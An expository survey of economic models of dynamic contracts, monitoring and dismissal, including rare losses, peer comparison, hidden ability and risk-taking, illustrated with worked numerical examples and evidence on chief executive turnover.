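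Fuchs (2007), in *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations*, shows how to reduce the waste over several periods. In a relationship of fixed length, the best contract burns money only after the worst possible sequence of results. In the charity example, with two tasks and no feedback between them, the principal gives the money away only if both tasks fail. The sum at stake has to rise from 2 to 10, as in the earlier example of pooled penalties, but the average waste stays at 0.4 and now covers two tasks instead of one. The principal must again keep its evaluations secret until the end, or the agent would stop working hard after a success.

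When the relationship has no fixed end, Fuchs finds that the principal loses nothing by paying a constant wage above the agent's outside option and giving no feedback until it fires the agent. One advantage of a constant wage is that the principal cannot avoid paying a bonus by lying about performance. A series of short contracts could not provide the same incentive, because the threat of dismissal depends on results from many periods.

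Fuchs also finds that longer intervals between reviews are better but harder to implement. In the example, the sum at stake rises fivefold with each extra task and reaches 250 for a block of four, far more than most jobs could put at risk. As in Radner's model, very patient parties can use long reviews and come close to the efficient outcome. Their agents work for long stretches without knowing how they are doing, and learn of a bad review only when they are dismissed.

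## Rare large losses, monitoring and common shocks

In DeMarzo and Sannikov's model, investors see a cash flow that fluctuates every day, so the agent's promised value moves in small steps. A refinery or a bank may instead report steady profits for years until an explosion or a collapse in asset prices. Some principals can also pay for inspections or compare the agent's results with those of other agents in the same industry. The best dismissal rule and a hard-working agent's risk of losing the job differ across these cases.

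### How far a loss must lower promised value

*Large Risks, Limited Liability, and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2010) studies an agent whose effort makes large, infrequent losses less likely. One of its examples is the 2005 explosion at a BP refinery in Texas, after which a review panel criticized the company's managers for poor leadership on safety. No manager could pay for damage on that scale, so the principal can threaten only the agent's future pay.

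Suppose a project earns 10 a year before losses, and each loss costs the principal 100. If the agent is careful, losses occur at a rate of λ = 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years on average. Carelessness raises the rate by Δλ = 0.2 to 0.25, or one every four years on average, and saves the agent effort worth B = 2 a year.

Over a short interval dt, a careless agent gains B dt and raises the chance of a loss by Δλ dt. If each loss lowers promised value by H, carelessness costs the agent HΔλ dt on average. The agent is therefore careful if

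H ≥ B/Δλ = 2/0.2 = 10.

This formula does not include the damage from a loss, so a drop of 10 would still be enough to make the agent careful if each loss cost the principal 1,000 instead of 100. Biais and colleagues show that the best contract uses the smallest sufficient drop, just as DeMarzo and Sannikov's contract sets β no higher than needed to keep the agent honest.

Between losses, promised value W grows by 0.1W + λH a year if the agent's discount rate is 10% and the agent receives no pay. The λH term, 0.5 in the example, makes up for the risk that a loss will reduce W. An agent with a promised value of 15 therefore gains 2 in a year without losses.

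As in the diffusion model, the agent is less patient than the principal, so pay begins only when promised value reaches an upper threshold. If the principal's discount rate is 5% and the project cannot grow, this threshold is about 22.7 when solved numerically. At the threshold, the agent receives a steady income of about 2.8 a year. A loss stops the income and lowers promised value to 12.7, and the agent then needs about four and a half years without another loss to return to the threshold.

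### Shrinking the project or holding a lottery

The agent must always have at least 10 to lose, because a smaller penalty for the next loss would not deter carelessness. If the agent's promised value is below 20 when a loss occurs, it falls below 10 and the principal can no longer motivate care at the project's current size. The principal can then shrink the project, or hold a lottery over whether to keep the agent, as in the earlier models with separate periods.

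| Promised value before the loss | Promised value after the loss | Share of the project that continues, or chance of keeping the job |
|---|---|---|
| 22.7 | 12.7 | 100% |
| 20 | 10 | 100% |
| 15 | 5 | 50% |
| 12 | 2 | 20% |

An agent who falls from 15 to 5 has half the required stake, and so either runs half the project or enters a lottery with an even chance of keeping all of it. Biais and colleagues find that the principal earns the same either way, but prefer downsizing because it would be easier to put into practice. If only one person can do the job, the lottery may be the only option.

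In the diffusion model, promised value moves continuously toward the threshold, so both parties can see dismissal coming. Here only a loss can lead to dismissal, and nobody can predict when one will occur. After a first loss lowers promised value from 22.7 to 12.7, the agent needs about three and a half years without a loss to reach 20, where one more loss would not put the job at risk. If the principal uses lotteries, about 6% of careful agents lose the job because their next loss comes before then, compared with 25% of careless ones.

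The pattern reverses when the rare events are successes. Biais and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier model by Sannikov, in which investors close the firm if the agent goes too long without reporting income. Both parties then know in advance when the firm will close if no success arrives.

Tian, Sun and Duenyas, in *Optimal Contract for Machine Repair and Maintenance*, combine the two kinds of event. Their agent maintains a machine while it runs and repairs it when it breaks, and the principal raises promised value after a repair and lowers it after a breakdown. If motivating repairs requires a reward at least as large as the penalty that motivates maintenance, the principal never needs a lottery, because each repair raises promised value enough to cover the penalty for the next breakdown. If the required reward is smaller, the principal may have to use lotteries, and it is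 sometimes optimal to reward a repair by more than the required minimum.

### Growth and insurance

In the model of Biais and colleagues, the principal can also expand the project, but only gradually. As in Clementi and Hopenhayn's model, the agent must first build up a large enough stake. Expansion starts before pay because it increases the total value the two parties share, whereas pay only transfers money from the principal to the agent. After a loss, pay stops first, and expansion stops if more losses follow.

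Growth can keep losses from shrinking a firm to nothing. In the example, if expansion is cheap enough to be always worthwhile, growing 2% a year is enough for the firm to grow without limit in the long run. If the firm can hardly grow at all, its size approaches zero, even if the agent is always careful.

In *Accident Risk, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (2008), Biais, Mariotti and colleagues also describe how an insurance policy could implement the contract. The firm holds cash equal to the agent's promised value. After an accident, the firm pays the first 10 of the damage and the insurer pays the other 90. The insurer's annual premium is about 3.4 when the firm's cash is at its maximum of 22.7, and rises to about 3.9 when an accident reduces the cash to 12.7. If the firm cannot afford its share of another accident, the policy requires it to shrink.

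### Governors and their prince

Myerson (2015), in *Moral Hazard in High Office and the Dynamics of Aristocracy*, applies a model of rare losses to governors who serve a prince. A governor's hidden corruption makes costly crises more likely, and a governor can also rebel. According to Tian and colleagues, the model is essentially that of Biais and colleagues, except that the prince and the governor are equally patient.

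As in DeMarzo and Sannikov's model, a principal who is as patient as the agent would like to defer pay forever. But governors won't believe a promise that is too large, so the prince defers pay only up to the largest debt they can trust him to honour.

Suppose this limit is 60 and each crisis lowers a governor's credit by 10. A governor with the full 60 can keep the office through five crises in quick succession, while one with only 10 loses it at the first. Myerson finds that high officials can become an entrenched aristocracy in the long run, with large claims on the ruler and little turnover. They are secure because they avoided crises in the past, which is partly luck.

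In Myerson's model, a prince should use a lottery to decide whether to dismiss a governor after bad results, because certain dismissal could provoke a rebellion. A governor who still has a chance of keeping the office has something to lose by rebelling. But the prince can sell a vacant office to the next governor, which gives him a reason to rig the lottery in favor of dismissal. Governors can trust the lottery only if some institution monitors the prince's decisions, so the model offers an explanation for constitutional limits on monarchs as well as for aristocratic privilege.

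When corruption costs the prince little, it can be efficient to forgive the losses of governors with little credit. Forgiveness weakens their incentive to be honest, but it avoids dismissing them.

### Paying for inspections

The principals above do not control what evidence they receive, but a principal who can pay for inspections does not have to rely on results alone. Wong (2023), in *Dynamic Monitoring Design*, lists Piskorski and Westerfield (2016) among the models in which the principal chooses how often bad news about the agent can arrive.

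In DeMarzo and Sannikov's example, shirking for a year lowered the cash flow by 10 and gave the agent a benefit of 8, so the sensitivity of promised value to results, β, had to be 0.8. Now suppose inspectors catch shirking at a rate of m a year and never accuse an agent who works. An agent whom they catch loses the entire promised value W, so the agent works if

10β + mW ≥ 8.

With W at 24 and m at 0.2, inspections provide 4.8 of the 8 needed, so β can fall from 0.8 to 0.32. The cost of noise in the investors' equation is proportional to the square of β, so it falls by 84%. At an inspection rate of one third, β can fall to zero, so bad luck no longer affects the agent.

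False dismissals can fall substantially. In the simplified career example, cutting β to 40% of its original level would reduce the noise in promised value from 5 to 2 and lengthen an honest agent's average career from 12 years to 75.

Inspections are a weaker threat to an agent with little left to lose. When W is 3, the same inspection rate provides only 0.6 of the 8, and β must stay at 0.74. Yet reducing exposure to luck would help most when the agent is this close to dismissal. The best inspection rate therefore need not rise or fall steadily with performance.

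### Bad news that leads to immediate dismissal

Real inspectors make mistakes. Wong lets the principal choose any kind of monitoring, but more precise monitoring costs more. The wage is fixed and the principal cannot see the revenue, so the agent's incentives come entirely from the principal's decision to keep or dismiss the agent based on the monitoring results.

If the agent must work for as long as the job lasts, the principal does best to look for rare bad news and dismiss the agent as soon as it arrives. Bad news is a signal that is more likely if the agent shirks. Suppose it arrives at a rate of λ for a worker and Lλ for a shirker, so a higher L makes it more precise. Shirking saves the cost of effort c, but raises the risk of losing W by λ(L − 1). The agent works if

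λ(L − 1)W ≥ c.

The table shows how the required rate changes during a career when effort costs 1 a year. The values of W and L are invented.

| Stage of career | Promised value, W | Precision, L | Bad news about a worker | Bad news about a shirker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5 | 3 | once in 10 years | once in 3 years |
| Middle | 10 | 6 | once in 50 years | once in 8 years |
| Late | 15 | 11 | once in 150 years | once in 14 years |

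The agent's promised value rises while no bad news arrives, to compensate for the risk of dismissal. If the principal checks slightly more often at the start than under a constant rate of monitoring, the agents who remain have a higher promised value. They then have more to lose, so the principal can check them less often later. This can lower the cost of monitoring without changing the total risk of dismissal.

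Precision rises because the agent can react to news about the contract. An agent who learns that promised value has changed can adjust their effort, as Radner's agents do when they coast after a good start. Preventing this adds to the cost of motivating the agent, and Wong calls this added cost information exposure. It grows as promised value, W, rises, because dismissal then causes a larger drop in W. The principal therefore spends more on the precision of each signal and uses fewer signals.

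For the same reason, the principal does better to combine weak signals into a rarer one that is strong enough to justify dismissal by itself than to respond to each with a small change in promised value. Each small change would tell the agent a little more about where they stand. With the signals combined, the contract depends only on how long the agent has been in the job.

Wong's agent always works in this version, so every dismissal is still false. But the risk of dismissal falls so quickly that some agents never lose the job. For example, if the risk were 5% in the first year and fell by a fifth each year after that, about 78% of agents would stay forever. In DeMarzo and Sannikov's model, by contrast, every agent is eventually dismissed because of bad luck.

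The falling risk fits Mincer and Jovanovic's (1981) finding that workers become less likely to leave a job the longer they have held it. Wong offers the model as a complement to older explanations based on job search and experience, which predict a similar pattern. The pattern alone is therefore weak evidence that firms monitor in this way.

When both parties become twice as patient, the best monitoring scheme unfolds at half the speed and their payoffs stay the same. Greater patience therefore does not bring them closer to efficiency, although it does in Radner's model. The principal here responds to patience by buying less information, whereas Radner's principal receives a fixed flow of results for free.

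The principal in Wong's model may also need to commit to keeping the agent as long as there is no bad news. If monitoring is expensive, the very precise signals needed for a long-serving agent can cost more than the agent's work is worth. The principal would then prefer to dismiss the agent even without bad news. If monitoring is cheap, keeping the agent is always profitable, so the principal does not need this commitment.

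In an extension, the principal can also let the agent stop working but keep the job, which Wong calls tenure. One possible contract begins with a trial period of fixed length. The principal dismisses the agent if bad news arrives during the trial and otherwise grants tenure at the end. In another, the principal looks for good news instead, grants tenure when it arrives, and dismisses the agent if none has arrived by the end of the trial.

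### Comparing agents with their peers

Other agents' results can provide cheaper evidence than an inspection. Suppose a shop's sales fall by 20. If sales at similar shops also fell by 20, the manager probably did nothing wrong. If sales elsewhere rose by 10, the same fall is much stronger evidence against the manager. Sales at other shops don't reveal this manager's effort on their own, but they help the firm infer it from the manager's own sales.

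This applies the informativeness principle, which economists associate with Bengt Holmström. It holds that rewards and punishments should depend on a signal if it adds to what the principal can otherwise infer about the agent's effort. Basing them on a signal that adds nothing would only expose the agent to more risk.

To see how much a comparison helps, suppose an agent's yearly result is the sum of effort, a shock common to all agents, and individual luck. The standard deviation is 16 for the common shock and 12 for individual luck. The two are independent, so their variances add to 256 + 144 = 400 and the total standard deviation is 20, as in DeMarzo and Sannikov's example.

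The principal subtracts a fraction k of the average result of n peers, who face the same common shock and have independent luck of their own. What remains has a variance of

(1 − k)² × 256 + 144 + k² × 144/n.

The first term is the part of the common shock that the principal has not removed, and the last is the peers' own luck, which the comparison adds. The sum is smallest when k = 256/(256 + 144/n).

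| Number of peers | Best fraction to subtract, k | Remaining variance | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 400 | – |
| 1 | 0.64 | 236 | 41% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 158 | 61% |
| Very many | 1 | 144 | 64% |

With ten peers, one year of adjusted results is as informative about effort as roughly two and a half years of raw results. In the simplified career example, reducing the variance of promised value by 61% would lengthen an honest agent's average career from 12 years to about 30.

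A badly chosen comparison can increase the variance. If the common shock had a variance of only 36 and individual luck accounted for the other 364, subtracting a single peer's whole result would raise the variance from 400 to 728. The best fraction to subtract would be 0.09, which would remove less than 1% of the variance. The calculation assumes that agents cannot affect each other's results. If they could, an agent might gain by sabotaging a peer.

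### When a contract should reward luck

Filtering out common shocks gives the principal better evidence about the agent's past effort. But a shock can also change how much the job will be worth in future, and therefore the cost of dismissing the agent.

In the earlier two-period contract, the principal's best choice after a first failure was to dismiss the agent if a success yielded 4 and keep the agent if it yielded 10. Now suppose a first success yields 4, but the market price may then change, so that a second success yields either 4 or 10 with equal probability. Everyone can see the price and nobody controls it. The principal learns the new price before deciding whether to dismiss the agent.

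| Rule after a first failure | First bonus | Principal's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep the agent | 2 | 3.00 |
| Always dismiss the agent | 1.4 | 2.94 |
| Dismiss only if the price is low | 1.7 | 3.21 |

Threatening dismissal at only one of the two prices saves an average of 0.24 in first-period bonuses, whichever price it is. Carrying out the threat costs the principal an average of 0.03 in lost profit at the low price and 0.51 at the high price. The best contract therefore treats two agents with the same failure differently because of a price that neither of them affected. The price contains no information about their effort, but it determines how much profit the principal loses by dismissing them.

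DeMarzo, Fishman and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Agency and the q Theory of Investment*, find the same effect in continuous time. In their model, investors raise the agent's promised value when a lasting shock makes the firm more profitable, even though they can see that the agent did not cause it. Promising the agent more has a lower net cost in good times, because a higher promised value makes dismissal less likely and avoiding dismissal is worth more when the firm is more profitable. A lasting negative shock lowers the promised value and moves a blameless agent closer to dismissal.

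DeMarzo and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why executive pay often depends on a firm's absolute results instead of its performance relative to competitors. The argument applies only to shocks that last. A storm that closes every shop for a week does not change the value of a manager's future work, so the owner should disregard it. If a new motorway permanently diverts customers from the whole district, the owner may be right to dismiss a manager after losses that would not have justified dismissal before the road opened.

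## When ability is hidden as well as effort

Most of the contracts described so far use dismissal only to motivate agents. When agents also differ in ability, a dismissal threshold can improve the quality of the staff, but it can also lower it by keeping low-ability agents and losing high-ability ones.

Suppose an able agent succeeds at 70% of tasks when working and 50% when shirking, while a less able agent succeeds at 50% and 30%, respectively. The principal keeps anyone who succeeds at at least 6 of 10 tasks. Even if everyone works, the principal dismisses 15% of able agents and keeps 38% of less able ones, though a longer record would reduce both errors.

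The principal cannot tell an able agent who shirks from a less able one who works, however long the record, because both succeed half the time. To draw any conclusion about ability, the principal has to work out who chooses to work, and that depends on the dismissal rule.

### A threat that needs no commitment

Banks and Sundaram (1998), in *Optimal Retention in Agency Problems*, study a long-lived principal who hires a series of short-lived agents. The principal sees neither ability nor effort, can influence agents only by keeping or replacing them, and cannot commit to a retention rule in advance. They give conditions under which there are equilibria where the principal keeps an agent only if results exceed a cutoff and more able agents take better actions.

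In an invented example, each agent can serve at most two periods, and half of all new agents are able. Without effort, an able agent succeeds with probability 0.7 and a less able one with probability 0.2. Both types value a second period in the job at 1. Raising the chance of success by e costs an able agent 5e² and a less able one 10e². If the principal keeps only those who succeed in the first period, an able agent chooses e = 0.1 and a less able one chooses e = 0.05.

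| Agent | Chance of success, first period | Chance of success, second period |
|---|---|---|
| Able | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Less able | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Average new agent | 0.53 | – |
| Average agent after a success | – | 0.58 |
| Average agent after a failure, if kept | – | 0.31 |

A principal who follows this rule averages 0.54 successes per period in the long run. Keeping an agent who has just succeeded brings 0.58, which is above that average, and keeping one who has just failed brings 0.31, which is below it. The principal therefore wants to follow the rule even without having promised to. Stiglitz and Weiss's lender, by contrast, needed a reputation to make its threat credible.

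When there are many possible results instead of two, the same reasoning implies that the principal dismisses the agent if the result falls below a cutoff. Able agents tend to do better, so if one result is good enough to justify keeping the agent, any better result is too.

Able agents work harder in the example because effort costs them less, while the job is worth the same to everyone. Their extra effort widens the gap in first-period success rates from 0.50 to 0.55, which makes the results slightly more informative about ability.

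Banks and Sundaram also find that a retained agent's productivity must fall over time. In the example, an agent in the second period faces no further retention decision, so the agent stops making an effort. Retained agents are still more productive on average than untried ones, because most of those who succeed are able.

More surprisingly, agents of a given type are more productive when types differ than when everyone is of that type. Suppose all agents in the example were able. An agent kept for a second period would succeed with probability 0.70 and a hard-working newcomer with probability 0.80, so the principal would always hire the newcomer. Agents would foresee this and make no effort, and each would succeed with probability 0.70. When some agents are less able, a success distinguishes an able agent from them, so able agents have a reason to work hard.

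The principal does not benefit from this extra effort overall. It gets 0.54 per period from the mixed group, but would get 0.70 from able agents who never tried. Banks and Sundaram find that adding uncertainty about types cannot benefit the principal, except in cases they consider uninteresting.

### Managers who see their own productivity change

A manager who suits a firm now may not suit it after a new technology arrives. In Garrett and Pavan (2012), *Managerial Turnover in a Changing World*, each period's cash flow is the sum of the manager's productivity, effort and luck, and the firm sees only the total. The manager knows their starting productivity before signing the contract and privately observes every later change. The firm can commit to a contract, and if it dismisses the manager, it hires a successor at random from the same population.

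The best contract bases retention on what managers report about changes in their productivity, and uses cash flows only to set pay. The firm can learn little about productivity from cash flows, because a manager whose productivity has dropped can produce the same pattern of results by working harder. It therefore gives managers a reason to report changes honestly, for example by letting them choose among pay schemes.

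This requires managers who don't mind risk and are not short of cash. Garrett and Pavan note that if managers had too little cash, the firm might have to threaten to dismiss them after poor results to motivate effort, as in limited-liability models.

A manager whose productivity is one unit higher than a colleague's could claim to be only as productive as the colleague and deliver the same cash flow with one unit less effort. To get honest reports, the firm must therefore pay productive managers a rent. It can reduce this rent by making the contract for less productive managers less attractive to more productive ones, with weaker incentives and a stricter standard for keeping the job.

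The stricter standard deters imitation mainly in the early years, because the manager's initial advantage fades. If 80% of an advantage carries over each year, a manager who starts one unit ahead expects to be 0.8 ahead in the second year, 0.41 in the fifth and 0.13 in the tenth. A threat of dismissal in the second year therefore reduces the imitator's expected gain much more than the same threat in the tenth. Dismissing a manager who has become productive is wasteful in any year, so the firm relaxes the standard over time.

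Under Garrett and Pavan's conditions, a manager is dismissed only if their productivity is lower than at any earlier time in the job.

The firm's leniency is part of the contract that maximizes its profit, although to an outsider the firm may seem to be protecting an entrenched manager. Other economists explain entrenchment by the influence that long-serving managers gain over the board. Jovanovic's older explanation is that firm and worker gradually learn how well they are matched, so surprises become rarer. In Garrett and Pavan's model, however, the firm grows more lenient even when the quality of its information does not change.

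The prediction applies to managers with the same productivity. The overall share of managers who keep their jobs need not rise with tenure, because the mix of managers also changes. A researcher with data only on tenure and departures therefore cannot test the prediction.

### Why the firm departs from the efficient rule

The efficient rule keeps a manager whenever continuing creates at least as much total value as hiring a replacement, no matter who receives that value. In Garrett and Pavan's model, this rule is a productivity cutoff that does not change with tenure.

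The firm's desire to reduce the current manager's rent makes it dismiss too readily. But a new manager would also earn a rent, so a replacement is worth less to the firm than to the firm and the new manager together, which makes the firm too lenient. The first effect fades with the current manager's tenure, while the second does not. If the first effect is stronger at the start, the firm therefore dismisses too many managers early and keeps too many later. Otherwise, it keeps too many throughout.

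Garrett and Pavan give an example with two periods. Starting productivity is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and effort e costs e²/2. Productivity in the second period is γ times its starting level plus a new shock with the same spread. A new hire has an expected productivity of 0, so the efficient rule replaces everyone who starts below 0, or half of all managers. Garrett and Pavan find that the firm replaces too many if γ is above 0.845 and too few if it is below. Solving the example for several values of γ gives:

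| Persistence, γ | Firm's cutoff | Share of managers replaced | Efficient share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 53% | 50% |
| 0.845 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | −0.13 | 37% | 50% |
| 0.3 | −0.36 | 14% | 50% |
| 0.2 | none | 0% | 50% |

A manager with a productivity of 0 could create a surplus of 0.5 in the second period. The firm expects a profit of only about 0.17 from a new hire after subtracting the rent. If γ is 0.5, it expects a profit of 0.28 from a current manager who started at 0, because what that manager knew when signing is now only half as relevant. The firm therefore keeps this manager and some worse ones.

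If γ is 1, the manager's initial knowledge keeps all its value, and the firm expects only 0.125. Hiring someone new is then better, partly because the firm gains more from a very productive newcomer than it loses from a very unproductive one.

Garrett and Pavan suggest that policies that encourage turnover, such as a temporary tax incentive after a change of management or a mandatory retirement age, could in principle raise welfare. In the example, such a policy would raise welfare at γ = 0.5 but lower it at γ = 1, and a government is unlikely to know how persistent managers' productivity is in each industry.

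The prediction that firms are too lenient also depends on what the firm can observe. In *Dynamic Contracting with Long-Term Consequences*, Vasama (2016) assumes that the firm observes how well the manager fits the firm, and that today's effort improves the match in all later periods. The manager has limited liability, so the firm must motivate effort partly by threatening dismissal. It dismisses too many managers early on, relaxes the threat after good results, and never keeps a manager whom the efficient rule would replace.

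It can be efficient to keep a manager after a match turns bad, because the match may recover. Suppose the discount rate is 10%, full effort raises yearly output by 0.1 each year, and luck changes it with a standard deviation of 1. If replacing the manager is worth 0 to the firm, then under Vasama's formula for the efficient rule, the firm keeps the manager until losses reach about 2.8 a year.

Vasama fixes the value of a replacement in advance and uses the same value for the firm and the efficient benchmark. The successor's rent, which makes the firm too lenient in Garrett and Pavan's model, therefore cannot make the firm's dismissal decisions differ from the efficient ones. The models differ mostly in whether a firm that hires a new manager must also pay that manager for private information.

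### When both sides are learning

The manager in Garrett and Pavan's model knows more than the firm from the first day. In DeMarzo and Sannikov (2017), *Learning, Termination, and Payout Policy in Dynamic Incentive Contracts*, neither side knows at the start how profitable the project is. Both learn from its output, and they can abandon it if profitability seems too low. The agent gains an informational advantage only by shirking, which lowers current output and misleads the principal about the project's future profitability.

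Suppose the investors and the agent both believe that a project earns an average of 10 a year. The agent secretly takes 1 and keeps 0.8 of it. The investors see a worse result and lower their estimate of yearly earnings to, say, 9.8. The agent knows what caused the drop and still expects 10. From then on, the agent can take 0.2 every year and deliver just what the investors expect, so they never correct their mistake.

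If the agent keeps 0.8 of each unit taken, the 0.2 is worth 0.16 a year. At a discount rate of 15%, that is worth about 1.07 today if the project runs forever. This information rent raises the total gain from taking the first unit from 0.8 to about 1.87.

To keep the agent honest, the contract must now reduce promised value by 1.87 for each unit of missing cash, more than twice as much as before. An earlier version, DeMarzo and Sannikov's *Learning in Dynamic Incentive Contracts*, likewise sets the sensitivity of the agent's payoff to account for both moral hazard and the difference in information. With higher sensitivity, an honest agent loses more from bad luck.

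The investors can also reduce the temptation by closing the project sooner, because the rent lasts only as long as the project. If the project were certain to close after five years, misleading the investors would be worth 0.56 instead of 1.07, and a sensitivity of 1.36 would be enough to motivate honesty. But some projects would then close while they were still worth running.

In the best contract for a young firm that is short of funds, poor performance permanently raises the level of estimated profitability at which the firm closes. A temporary increase would reduce the agent's rent by less, because an agent who had misled the investors could continue to profit after the threshold fell back. A permanent increase also weakens the temptation to shirk at every earlier date, because the agent gains from shirking only while the project continues.

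Suppose two firms both have an estimated profit of 5 a year. One had a bad start, and its threshold has risen to 6. The other started well and has a threshold of 4. The contract closes only the first, although everyone agrees they are equally promising.

A mature firm has a fixed threshold and pays smooth dividends. After an unexpectedly good year, both sides think the firm is more profitable. The contract increases the firm's financial cushion to match, so the extra earnings go there instead of into dividends. If profitability depends only on the agent's private ability, a simple equity contract is optimal.

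Unlike in Spear and Srivastava's model, promised value alone cannot summarize the record here, because shirking has lasting hidden effects. The contract must also track the investors' view of the project, since the temptation to mislead them depends on how long the project is likely to last.

Learning and hidden effort don't always lead to wasteful dismissals. *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) combines hidden ability, hidden effort and private learning about whether a project is good. According to their slides, *Contracts for Experimentation*, only the interaction of these features prevents an efficient outcome. This result does not apply directly to DeMarzo and Sannikov's setting, where the agent's lack of funds also matters.

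### Results that look too good

In the models so far, agents could affect the average result but not how widely it varied. Espinosa and Ray (2022), in *Too Good To Be True?*, let them choose that too. The agent is either good or bad, knows which, and wants to keep the job. The agent's type fixes the average result, but the agent can add risk beyond a minimum that nobody can avoid. The principal sees the result but not the risk.

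Suppose an able fund manager earns 10% on average and a poor one 0%. Either can keep the standard deviation of returns as low as 5 percentage points, and can add risk at no cost. The investor thinks a replacement is as likely to be able as the current manager.

If both types took the minimum risk, the investor would keep anyone who earned more than 5%, halfway between the two averages. A poor manager would keep their job only 16% of the time, but could double that chance to about 32% by raising the standard deviation to 11. An able manager earns more than 5% on average, so they want as little risk as possible.

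Once poor managers take more risk, a very high return becomes evidence against the manager. With standard deviations of 5 and 11, a return of 30% is more than 30 times as likely to come from a poor manager as from an able one. The investor should therefore set an upper limit as well as a lower one. Solving the example numerically gives a standard deviation of about 11 for poor managers, and the investor keeps those who earn between 3.5% and 21.6%:

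| Manager | Dismissed for a low return | Kept | Dismissed for a high return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Poor | 62% | 35% | 3% |

The upper limit rarely matters here, and most dismissals still follow low returns. Hidden risk has a larger effect on false retention. If the investor could see the risk, a poor manager would have to copy the able manager's choice to avoid revealing their type. If both took the minimum risk, a simple cutoff at 5% would keep only 16% of poor managers instead of 35%.

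Espinosa and Ray show that, in their basic model, a simple cutoff for keeping the agent can hold only if the principal rates the current agent more highly than a replacement and the unavoidable noise is large. A poor agent who is well regarded has less reason to gamble. Suppose the current agent is good with probability 3/4 and a replacement would have to be good with probability 1/2 to be worth hiring. The cutoff then fails if the minimum standard deviation of the noise is less than about two thirds of the gap between good and poor agents' average results.

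If raising or lowering the noise is costly, a simple cutoff for keeping agents fails in all but exceptional cases. It also fails when each agent can serve at most two terms and the principal can always hire another from the same population. The problem remains if agents can raise their average result through hidden effort. When two agents compete and exactly one is good, Espinosa and Ray find that the principal should keep the one whose result is closer to a target, even if the other's result is higher.

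Making results more precise can also reduce effort. If the two types are far enough apart and results contain no noise, a single result reveals the agent's type. Neither type then makes any effort, because the able agent will keep the job and the less able one will lose it whatever they do. A principal who values effort would add some noise, to give the less able agent enough chance of keeping the job to make effort worthwhile.

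There is little evidence for upper limits. Espinosa and Ray cite the chief executive of Skandia Fund Management, who told the economist Hvide that the firm gradually drops fund managers whose returns are too high or too low compared with an index. Across the mutual fund industry, however, investors put more money into funds with higher returns, which suggests a minimum return with no upper limit. Espinosa and Ray reply that skill differences between funds may be small compared with market noise, in which case their basic model would predict the same pattern. This is reasonable, but it makes mutual funds a poor test of the theory. Younger fund managers with a reputation to build would be a better test, but Espinosa and Ray know of no systematic study of them.

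### Errors from noise and errors by design

A wrong dismissal comes from noise if the principal would have kept the agent had it known the agent's ability, and from the contract if it would have dismissed the agent anyway. In the two-period example of Banks and Sundaram's results, the principal would have kept the one in five able agents who fail. Espinosa and Ray's investor would also have kept every able manager, although poor managers create some of the noise that misleads the investor.

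In Garrett and Pavan's model, the firm already knows its managers' productivity because they report it honestly. With γ at 0.5, the firm keeps the 13% of managers whose productivity starts between −0.13 and 0, even though it expects a new hire to be more productive. It makes these errors deliberately because they raise its profit over the whole relationship.

Both kinds of error can occur under a single contract. Suppose a project truly earns 7 a year and is worth continuing if it earns more than 4. After a bad start, the contract requires closing the project if the shared estimate of its yearly earnings is below 6. If bad luck has reduced that estimate to 3, closing the project is an error due to noise, which further results would probably have corrected. If the estimate is 5, both sides think the project should continue, and they close it only because the contract requires it.

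More evidence reduces errors due to noise, but it removes deliberate errors only if it also reduces the rent behind them, for example by showing the firm a manager's productivity directly. Reversing these decisions as they arose would not help either, because in Garrett and Pavan's model productive managers would foresee the reversals and find it more attractive to pass as unproductive. The firm would then have to pay them more from the start.

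Dismissal records alone rarely show which kind of error a firm has made. A firm that becomes more lenient towards long-serving managers may have learned that they are able, may be rewarding past effort with job security, or may no longer gain much by reducing their rents. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need a measure of ability that does not depend on the dismissal decision, but they usually have to estimate ability from the same noisy results the firm saw.

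## Evidence from chief executives and football managers

Dismissals are easier to study in football than in business. A company reports results a few times a year and often prefers to present a dismissal as a retirement. A football club plays every week, and statisticians record each shot. According to Bryson (2024), dismissals account for over 70% of head coaches' departures.

### How many chief executives leave because of bad results

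Firms do not have to say why a chief executive left, so most researchers classify departures as forced or voluntary using press reports, the executive's age and the time between the announcement and the departure. These studies typically count between 13% and 21% of departures as forced.

Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, estimate how many CEO departures would not have happened if the firm had done well, without sorting departures into forced and voluntary. Their sample covers 2,977 US firms and 2,727 departures between 1993 and 2011, and they measure performance by the firm's stock return relative to its industry.

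Among the best-performing tenth of firms over three years, 7.7% of chief executives leave each year, and Jenter and Lewellen assume that none of them leave because of bad results. Among the worst-performing tenth, 18.7% leave. After adjusting for executives who would have left that year anyway, they estimate that about 12% of chief executives in this group leave each year because of bad results. Across all firms, the average is 4.4% a year, so bad results account for 38% of all departures.

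This estimate is probably too low, because even a firm in the top tenth may lose an executive who would have stayed if results had been even better. In a second method, the effect of performance fades gradually instead of stopping at a cutoff. Under this method, bad results account for an estimated 55% of departures.

Both figures are well above the share of departures that researchers usually class as forced, because many departures they class as voluntary also follow bad results. The rate of voluntary departures rises from 6.8% a year in the top twentieth of firms by performance to 13.7% in the bottom twentieth. Some of these executives may have chosen to retire after a bad year, so the 38% and 55% are estimates of the share of departures caused by bad results, not the share that were dismissals.

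The method also changes how job security appears to vary with tenure. The rate of forced departures falls from 4.6% in an executive's second year to 1.0% from the seventeenth year on, while the rate of departures due to performance falls only from 7.0% to 5.3%. Much of the apparent gain in security arises because researchers class older executives' departures as retirements. The models of Garrett and Pavan and of Wong can explain growing leniency, but leniency grows less than the rate of forced departures implies.

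### How long boards remember

Jenter and Lewellen find that executives' departures depend on the last three or four years of performance and not on anything earlier, and that boards respond to a new result almost as strongly in an executive's tenth year as at the start. If an executive's ability never changed, a board trying to estimate it should instead give every year's results the same weight, however old, and respond less to each new result as the record grows.

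Jenter and Lewellen conclude that boards are not simply learning about a chief executive's fixed ability. The executive's ability, or fit with the firm, might change often, as in Garrett and Pavan's model, and boards might be tracking those changes.

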